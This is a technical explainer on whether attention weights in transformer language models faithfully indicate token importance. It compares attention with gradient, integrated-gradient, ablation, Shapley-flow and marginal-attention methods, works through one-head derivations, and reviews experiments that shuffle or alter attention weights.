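# Attention weights as saliency signals for transformer models

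## What attention weights, value vectors and saliency scores are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to make a prediction, usually of the next token. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens by taking weighted averages of vectors computed from them. These vectors are called value vectors, and the weights are called attention weights. The model computes both whenever it runs, so the attention weights seem to give developers a readily available measure of how much each word in a prompt mattered to an answer. Researchers have argued for years about whether the weights actually measure this.

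### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation model. Its basic unit is the attention head. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ of the text as it enters a layer. The head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value vector:

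$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Queries and keys settle how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The value vector $v_j$ is what position $j$ then supplies. To get the proportions, the head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

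$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The share $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If three positions have scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall, and a head cannot give every position zero weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that vectors with many components produce large dot products, which push the softmax into regions where its derivative is almost zero. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

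The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions and multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

Position $j$ contributes the vector $a_{ij} W_O v_j$. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is only one factor in this product, so a position with a large weight may still contribute little if its value vector $v_j$ is small.

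Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The model is usually described as joining their results end to end and applying one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output projection and summing the results. The sum goes into what they call the residual stream, a running total at each position that starts as the token's embedding (its initial vector) and to which every layer adds its output. After the heads, a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its own result. Attention is thus the only operation that lets tokens affect one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. Elhage and colleagues also concluded from the algebra that which positions a head takes information from is separable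 from what information it takes. The attention weights record only the positions.

Stacking layers complicates the interpretation of attention weights in two ways. First, the vector at position $j$ contains only token $j$ and its place in the text in the first layer, but by the tenth layer it contains information from many tokens. A weight in the tenth layer therefore measures the share of attention given to position $j$, not to token $j$ alone. Second, the residual stream carries each position's own content to later layers without passing it through any head, so attention weights don't measure that transfer.

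### What the KV cache keeps

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and every new token draws on all the earlier ones. Under left-to-right masking, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model processes the whole prompt once and stores the keys and values of every layer in memory, in what is called the KV cache. For each new token, a head computes a single query, key and value, compares the query with all the keys, and takes a weighted sum of the values. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) sets out this procedure formally, and *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes the step as adding one row to the matrix of attention weights. With the cache, the attention work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the model recomputed all the weights, it would grow with the square of the length.

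The key-value cache keeps each token's value vector for as long as it keeps the token, but it doesn't store attention weights or the old queries needed to recompute them. A head uses each row of weights once, and later steps don't need it. Examining the weights later requires saving them as the model computes them or running the computation again.

The number of attention weights also grows faster with text length than the number of cached keys and values. In a head whose keys and values have 64 numbers each, as in the original transformer, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 128,000 cached numbers and 500,500 weights. At 10,000 tokens, the cache is ten times as large, at 1.28 million numbers, and there are about a hundred times as many weights, roughly 50 million.

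### Three ways to score input tokens

A saliency score is a number that expresses how much an input token mattered to a given output, such as the model's score for one class or one next word. Shading a text by these numbers gives a saliency map, or heatmap. The three basic ways to get the numbers are to read the attention weights, take a gradient, or remove tokens and see how the output changes.

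Reading attention weights requires only a forward pass, that is, running the model. For a next-word prediction, the obvious choice is the row of weights at the last position, because the prediction comes from there. In BERT, a transformer often used to classify text, it is the row for a special classification token. Either way, there is one row per head per layer, and the user has to select some or average them. The formula also limits attention weights as scores in two ways. They are never negative, so they cannot mark a token that counted against the output. A row of weights is also the same for every possible output, so it cannot distinguish the words that supported "Paris" from those that supported "London".

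A gradient is always computed with respect to a particular output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains the idea for image classifiers by starting with a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each pixel's coefficient shows the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the coefficients of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass from the output to the input computes all of these derivatives. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the method to word embeddings.

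Write $f_c(x)$ for the model's score for output $c$, where $x$ now stands for the input embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $\nabla_{x_i} f_c$ for the gradient with respect to the embedding of token $i$. The plain gradient score is the length of that gradient, and gradient times input is its dot product with the embedding itself:

$$s_i^{\text{grad}} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2, \qquad s_i^{\text{grad}\times\text{input}} = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

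Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish the plain gradient from gradient times input. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the input changed a little. Gradient times input estimates how much the actual input contributed to the output. The two can rank inputs differently even in a trivial model. If the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the gradients are 3 and 1, which puts $x_1$ first, but the contributions are 0.3 and 2, which puts $x_2$ first.

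Both scores fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the sole reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $b$, for text often a sequence of zero vectors, to the real input. In practice one takes $m$ steps:

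$$s_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one, and the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

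Saliency scores can also combine attention with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) builds on Grad-SAM, an earlier method that sets negative derivatives to zero and multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. This score requires a backward pass, so it loses the main computational saving of reading attention alone.

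Ablation is the most direct approach. One removes or masks a token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$s_i^{\text{abl}} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } 0)$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied ablation to images by covering one part at a time. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured how the probability of the correct sentiment label changed. Some words had negative importance. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive verdict, improved the model's prediction. Scoring $n$ tokens this way takes $n+1$ forward passes. A sentence with a word missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can change the output. Researchers nonetheless use ablation both to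 produce scores and to test scores from other methods.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlighting than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. This saliency map is useful and at times plausible, but it isn't faithful, because the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decision.

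Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people can only report whether a map matches what they would have looked at, not how the model works. They also warn against assuming that any mechanism is inherently interpretable, and cite attention as a case where researchers had assumed this without enough evidence. Finally, they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, and the practical question is how often and how badly it fails for a given model and task.

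### How attention heatmaps became popular

Attention and the practice of plotting its weights both predate the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a translation model built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word while updating an internal state. Earlier models of this kind had to compress the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues' model kept one vector per source word and computed a set of weights over those vectors for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights as a grid of English words against French ones. For "European Economic Area", the model aligned the French "zone" with "Area", two words further along, then moved back through the English adjectives one at a time. Anyone who knows some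 French can check this alignment at a glance. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a source vector in generating the next word.

The support for that reading was four plotted sentences that matched intuition, which is evidence of plausibility. Bastings and Filippova cite later work by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods outperformed attention even at word alignment.

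The use of attention maps spread nonetheless. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, laid them over photographs to show which region a captioning model weighted most heavily as it produced each word, and used them to investigate the model's mistakes. In 2016, Li and colleagues called attention an important way to explain neural models, at least for tasks such as translation, where outputs align with inputs. Vaswani and colleagues listed more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of the transformer and printed sample heatmaps in an appendix. Attention weights are appealing because they are positive, sum to 1, come one per token and require no extra derivation. Eggen and colleagues still defend using the weights in explanations, while granting that they "do not directly determine model outputs".

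The models behind attention heatmaps have changed. A typical text classifier of the late 2010s had a single attention step on top of a recurrent encoder. That step gave each word one weight, and the weighted sum went almost straight to the output. But the encoder had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. Bahdanau and colleagues described each vector as holding information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words, and *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) warned that heatmaps over such an encoder can mislead for this reason.

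A transformer has the blending problem in every layer after the first, and it has no single set of weights to plot. The original model had 18 attention sub-layers with 8 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. Six of the sub-layers were in the part that processes the source sentence and 12 were in the part that generates the translation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with many heads. Further heads, feed-forward networks and the residual stream lie between any one weight and the output. Most of the 2019 dispute between *Attention is not Explanation* and its reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, concerned single-attention classifiers, so applying results from those classifiers to a transformer requires fresh evidence.

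Three questions are open for transformers. The first is whether attention weights, with or without value vectors, identify the input tokens that the model used. The second is whether they do so as well as gradients. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer has no reason to settle for attention when a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, so attention has to be more accurate or save a useful amount of compute. The third is whether attention weights can improve training. Methods that reward a model for a whole response must divide the credit among its tokens, and attention weights offer a way to do this with little compute. This use sets a different standard, since a signal that doesn't accurately reflect the model's computation might still improve training.

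## What mathematical analysis shows about attention and gradients

In a small enough model, the attention weight, the gradient and the effect of removing a token are all short formulas in the same few quantities, so we can see exactly where they disagree. The smallest useful case is a single attention head at the position that makes the prediction, with its query $q$ held fixed. The head gives token $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ and computes $o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. The score for one class or one next word is linear in this output, $f = w \cdot o$, where $w$ includes the output projection.

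### The gradient of one head

The embedding $x_j$ affects the score by two routes, the value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ and the scaled dot product $s_j = q \cdot W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. The first route adds $\alpha_j W_V^\top w$ to the gradient. For the second, a small rise in $s_j$ increases $\alpha_j$ at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_i$ at the rate $\alpha_i \alpha_j$. Adding up the effects on the score gives

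$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j (w \cdot v_j - w \cdot o)$$

and the whole gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \underbrace{\alpha_j W_V^\top w}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\alpha_j (w \cdot v_j - w \cdot o)\, \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{softmax term}}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j} = \frac{W_K^\top q}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Both terms of the gradient scale with $\alpha_j$. Because $W_V^\top w$ is the same for every token, the value term alone would rank tokens by gradient length exactly as attention does. Only the softmax term can change this order, and it is zero for any token whose $w \cdot v_j$ equals the weighted average $w \cdot o$. Attention and plain gradients therefore often agree in a one-layer model.

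Gradient times input departs further from attention. Taking the dot product with $x_j$ gives

$$\nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j = \alpha_j\, w \cdot v_j + \alpha_j\, s_j\, (w \cdot v_j - w \cdot o)$$

Now both terms depend on $w \cdot v_j$, which reflects whether the token's value vector points along or against $w$, the direction used to compute the score. The attention weight does not measure this.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, proved the gradient formula for a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear read-out at the classification token. For this model, the gradient is the average of the expression above over the heads. The model has no skip connections or feed-forward network, and they warn that the correlation between attention and gradients may not carry over to deeper models. In one example review, every method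 they tried marked the word "questionable" as important, but only gradient times input and LIME (a method based on altering the input) marked it as negative. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

### The effect of removing a token

If token $j$ disappears, the remaining weights keep their proportions and grow until they sum to 1 again. The output becomes $(o - \alpha_j v_j)/(1 - \alpha_j)$, so the score changes by

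$$f_{\text{without } j} - f = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\; w \cdot (o - v_j)$$

This is the ablation score with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that $f$ increased when the token was removed. Some rules for dropping tokens from a KV cache build on this formula. It also equals $-\partial f/\partial s_j$ divided by $1-\alpha_j$, so the effect of removal and the softmax part of the gradient have nearly the same magnitude when the token's attention weight is small, and differ more as the weight grows.

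Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and that $w \cdot v$ is 0.1, 2.0 and −4.0. The score is 0.37.

| | Attention weight | $w \cdot v_j$ | Contribution $\alpha_j\, w \cdot v_j$ | $\partial f / \partial s_j$ | Change in score on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.19 | +0.63 |
| Token 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 | +0.41 | −0.54 |
| Token 3 | 0.05 | −4.0 | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.23 |

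Attention ranks the tokens correctly by the size of the removal effect but incorrectly by contribution, since the token with 70 percent of the attention contributes least. The attention weights also don't show that the second token supports the output and the third counts against it. The first token's contribution is positive, yet removing it raises the score, because its value of 0.1 is below the average of 0.37 and it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to the second token.

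The agreement with removal depends on these particular numbers. If the first token's value is 1.0 instead of 0.1, the score is 1.0 and the first token contributes 0.70 of it. Removing that token then changes nothing, because the other two also average 1.0. Attention and contribution both rank the first token highest, but removal gives it zero. So even in a model this small, there is more than one correct way to measure how much a token mattered, and anyone testing attention has to state which one they use.

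In a single head, the contribution $\alpha_j\, w \cdot v_j$ can be computed without a backward pass. But a deep network has no fixed $w$. The nearest equivalent is the derivative of the final score with respect to the head's output, which takes a backward pass to compute. Value-weighted attention avoids the backward pass by replacing $w \cdot v_j$ with the length of $v_j$. This accounts for small value vectors, but it leaves out the sign of the contribution and overrates long vectors that later layers don't use.

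Lopardo and colleagues also worked out what LIME computes in their one-layer model. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder token, records the scores and fits a linear model to them, with one coefficient per word. For a single head, their approximation to the coefficient is

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_j\, w \cdot v_j - \alpha'_j\, w \cdot v'_j\right)$$

where the primes mark the placeholder's weight and value vector at the same position. LIME therefore roughly recovers the contribution column of the table, less whatever the placeholder itself contributes, and the choice of placeholder affects the result. The proof assumes a long document with no repeated word in a still longer input window, although the formula also fitted LIME's output well on reviews that did repeat words. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture more than attention weights,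 because both include the read-out $w$ and can be negative. The formulas bear this out for one layer. They cannot show how large the difference is in a deep model, which is a matter for deletion tests.

### Whether a head's output determines its weights

Another objection to attention weights, which applies to every head of a standard transformer, is that different weights can give the same score. In the worked example, weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 give a score of 0.37. Weights of 0.400, 0.455 and 0.145 also give exactly 0.37, but they rank the second token highest. If each value vector were just the single number in the table, the two sets of weights would have the same effect on everything after the head.

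*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that different attention weights can give the same head output when the input is long enough. A head computes a weighted sum of $n$ vectors, one per token, which span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some combinations of the vectors cancel to zero, and adding the coefficients of such a combination to the weights leaves the output unchanged. The new weights must still sum to 1, which raises the threshold to $n > d_v + 1$, and none may be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive, but if a head puts practically all its weight on one token, even a tiny change may not be possible. Otherwise, above the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights give the same head output and the same prediction. BERT's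 value vectors have 64 numbers, so the ambiguity begins at 66 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out. They call the remainder effective attention, which can be negative and need not sum to 1. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective attention was identical to its raw attention up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as the passages grew longer. Averaged over heads, raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. That peak disappeared in effective attention, so most of this attention had no influence on the output.

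In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in Brunner and colleagues' proof. The proof shows that other weights would produce the same output, but not that the head could compute them. The dot products that go into the softmax form a matrix whose rank (the number of independent rows) is at most the key length $d_k$, and many alternative sets of weights would need a higher rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than previously claimed, though still not guaranteed to be unique. They also built variants with shorter keys or longer value vectors, which make alternatives harder to find. These variants classified text about as well as the standard design on ten datasets.

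Weights recorded during a forward pass still show which ones the head used, even if other weights would produce the same output. However, the proof undermines the inference from "this weight was large" to "the output depended on it". The same doubt applies to contributions, which under the alternative weights in the example are 0.04, 0.91 and −0.58 and still add up to 0.37.

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much the vectors inside BERT mix information from different tokens. They took the gradient of each internal vector with respect to every input embedding and computed each token's share of the total gradient length. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. The position's own token was usually still the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more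 at 30 percent of positions. In late layers, the one-head formulas therefore score mixtures of tokens.

### Attention flow and Shapley values

Another line of work asks whether attention scores satisfy the axioms of a fair division of credit. The standard of fairness is the Shapley value from game theory. Let the tokens be players, and let $u(S)$ be the payoff when only the tokens in the set $S$ take part. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all $n!$ orders in which the tokens could join:

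$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ u(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - u(P_i^R) \right]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in the order $R$. Shapley values add up to the full payoff, give equal credit to tokens that always add the same amount, and give no credit to a token that never adds anything. The number of model runs needed to compute them exactly grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

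Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff unless all tokens receive equal attention. Shapley values add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But a token's outgoing weights sum to 1, so adding a token always raises that total by exactly 1, and every token's Shapley value would be 1 regardless of how much attention it receives. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extended the proof to attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Scoring tokens by removing them one at a time doesn't generally give Shapley values either. If two tokens carry the same decisive information, removing either alone changes nothing, so both score zero, whereas their Shapley values would be equal and positive.

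"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" argues that attention flow scores are Shapley values. Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe between positions in neighbouring layers and computes the maximum flow through the whole network. A token's score is the flow that passes through it. The proof takes tokens from a single layer as the players and the total flow as the payoff, and it relies on the claim that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

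*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) uses a small counterexample to disprove the claim that attention flows are Shapley values. Two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 into the same node, whose only outgoing edge also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can deliver 0.5, and together they still deliver 0.5, so what one adds depends on whether the other is present. The Shapley values are 0.25 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may return 0.5 for one token and 0 for the other. Metzger and colleagues repaired the result by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value by construction, a correspondence they call trivial.

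Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, identified a second problem. A network often has many maximum flows, and the scores depend on which one the algorithm returns. They add a penalty that grows as the flow through a connection approaches its capacity, which leaves a single solution, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Their method can also set the capacities from the gradients of the attention weights, or from the product of weight and gradient.

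These theorems apply to networks built from real, multi-layer transformers, but the payoff being divided is flow, not the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. A network built from attention weights alone also contains no value vectors, so changing the third value in the three-token example from −4.0 to 4.0 would raise the score from 0.37 to 0.77 without changing any flow. The Shapley axioms guarantee that the flow is divided fairly, but not that the division reflects what the model computed.

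### The limits of a single score per token

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that one number per token, the form of explanation assumed in the comparison so far, is the wrong kind for transformers. An additive model gives each token a fixed amount and sums the amounts. People often read a saliency map this way, expecting that deleting a word with a score of 0.3 should lower the output by 0.3.

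The proof uses a text that repeats a single word. In an additive model, each repetition adds the word's contribution again. In a transformer without positional information, every copy of the word has the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output is the same for one copy as for ten. Therefore, no such transformer, with any number of layers, can represent an additive model exactly, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

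Real transformers encode positions, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. Leemann and colleagues argue that the feed-forward layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible input, which no network of reasonable size could learn to do. They tested this on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2, with positional information left in. They trained the models on synthetic texts from a ten-word vocabulary in which the correct answer was exactly additive, then gave them inputs that repeated the word "perfect" more and more times. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, whereas simple fully connected networks learned the linear relationship.

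As a replacement they propose SLALOM, a model that gives each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

SLALOM uses the formula from the one-head example, with a fixed value and importance score for each word. It gets these scores by fitting the formula to a model's outputs, not from the model's attention weights. On film reviews, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it affected the output only when little else was present. Averaged over the three models, the rank correlation with the word weights of a simple word-counting classifier was 0.64 for the value scores and only 0.34 for the importance scores. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random words from a sentence, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70 percent less error than the next best method.

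SLALOM can also rank tokens by a single score, $v \exp(s)$, which is proportional to a token's contribution. Leemann and colleagues present this score as the derivative of the output as a token fades out. But differentiating their formula gives $\alpha_i (v_i - F)$, the same expression as $\partial f/\partial s_j$ above. The two scores can rank tokens differently unless $F$ is close to zero.

The additive result is as much a problem for gradients and single-token removal as for attention, since each method gives one number per token. It rules out an exact additive description that holds for all texts, but a linear approximation around one particular text could still be useful, and gradients and LIME explanations are meant to provide only that.

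### Marginal attention and the Jacobian

The most direct comparison of attention with gradients in full language models comes from Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, and average over all the positions that attend to it:

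$$m_j^{(h)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} a_{ij}^{(h)}\, \lVert W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)} \rVert$$

They call this the marginal attention of head $h$ to token $j$. Summing over all heads in all layers and rescaling gives one number per token. They compare these numbers with the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output score at every position with respect to every input embedding. The marginal influence of token $j$ is the sum of the sizes of all derivatives that involve it.

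In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.635 across 85 documents, after a correction for position in the text. The correlation fell to 0.534 without the value vectors and was close to zero between mismatched documents. A quantity computed in a single forward pass therefore tracks a gradient measure moderately well in this 24-layer model, but the result comes from one model. The Jacobian measures how sensitive the output is to a token, which can differ from how much the token contributes. Marginal attention averages over all output positions, so it describes a token's role in the whole document and cannot explain one particular answer.

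The one-head derivation suggests why marginal attention and the Jacobian are related. If the attention weights stay fixed, only the value term of the gradient is left, and the derivative of a head's output at position $i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $a_{ij} W_O W_V$. Multiplying $x_j$ by this matrix gives a vector whose length is exactly what marginal attention adds up. Marginal attention sums these lengths over heads, while the Jacobian takes the size of the summed matrices, so the two diverge if heads cancel each other out. In four trained models, Maiorca and colleagues found that cancellation reduced the total by at most 17 percent compared with heads whose outputs point in unrelated directions. They describe the derivation as heuristic. It covers one layer and drops the softmax term, and their extension to several layers relies on an assumption about evenly spread attention that a left-to-right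 model cannot satisfy exactly.

They also prove a theorem, but it concerns only the Jacobian. If two models give nearly the same next-token scores, and keep doing so when one input embedding moves slightly, then their marginal influences must be close. The theorem assumes that the models are smooth, that each prediction depends on the latest token, and that dependence on earlier tokens fades with distance, but it does not assume that the models use attention. Consistent with this, the marginal influence of Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average marginal attention of transformers, compared with 0.50 for the marginal influence of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer. Across 67 models, each model's marginal attention to tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of the others. A signal this similar across models carries much more information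 about the text than about what is peculiar to one model's reasoning.

By contrast, the way attention divides among heads differs between models but is stable across documents. Maiorca and colleagues used this to decide how many KV cache entries each head should keep. They computed each head's share once per model, from a pass in which the model repeats a document, and used an existing scoring rule to choose the entries within each head. With the cache of the language model Qwen3-8B cut to an eighth, this method scored 91.8 on RULER, a long-text benchmark. The full cache scored 95.4, and the same scoring rule with a standard way of dividing the cache scored 72.8.

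The gain depended on which positions the attention was measured from. In a variant that set each head's share in proportion to its attention, the score was 91.9 with attention from the repetition pass and 53.0 with attention from the model's ordinary pass over the document. The ordinary-pass weights, which a model computes anyway, were worse for this purpose than the standard method.

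## Experiments that change the attention weights

The algebra of a single head does not show how much a trained model's prediction depends on its particular attention weights. In 2019 several groups tested this by changing the weights and recording the effect on the output. Most of them used recurrent text classifiers with a single attention step. The encoder was usually a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. The hidden states serve as the value vectors, and a final layer takes their weighted average as input.

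### Attention compared with other importance scores

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should rank words roughly as other importance scores do, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They trained LSTM classifiers on film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge summaries, and also tested question answering and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

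For the first test, they gave each word two comparison scores. One was the size of its ablation score, which they call leave-one-out, and the other was the size of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that about 70 percent of pairs agree. The table gives some of the mean correlations, with a range where the classes differ.

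| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
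| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The agreement was weak in the LSTMs. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

The last column comes from a simpler model in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Its agreement is higher partly by construction, because holding the weights fixed leaves only the value term of the one-head gradient, which is proportional to the attention weight. In an LSTM, each word influences many hidden states, so this proportionality no longer holds. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the weak agreement.

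A low correlation counts against attention only if the other score is right. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, relays the objection that a test of agreement assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. Replications on transformers support this objection. *Order in the Court* (2021) repeated the comparison on DistilBERT with several attribution methods. Attention's mean correlation with them was 0.17, close to the 0.18 for an LSTM. But the attribution methods' mean correlation with one another on DistilBERT was only 0.11, lower than their correlation with attention, compared with 0.43 on the LSTM. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also reported weak agreement between attention and attribution methods on both architectures.

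### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and took the median change in the predicted probabilities. In many texts the change was small even though one word had started with a large weight. In one negative film review with high attention on "waste", shuffling changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Texts labelled positive for diabetes were an exception. A few words are nearly enough to make that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction a lot.

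They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum divergence. In the film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either is misleading.

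The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose that "great" and "superb" each have a value of 1 along the direction $w$ that the final layer reads, and that their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the weights leaves the score at 1, but in the original run the vector for "great" contributed nine tenths of it. The heatmap therefore describes the computation correctly even though the words are interchangeable. In a different model, the recurrent network might copy the verdict "negative" into every hidden state. Swapping weights would again leave the prediction unchanged, but we could learn little about the word "waste" from a large weight on it. The experiment cannot distinguish these two cases.

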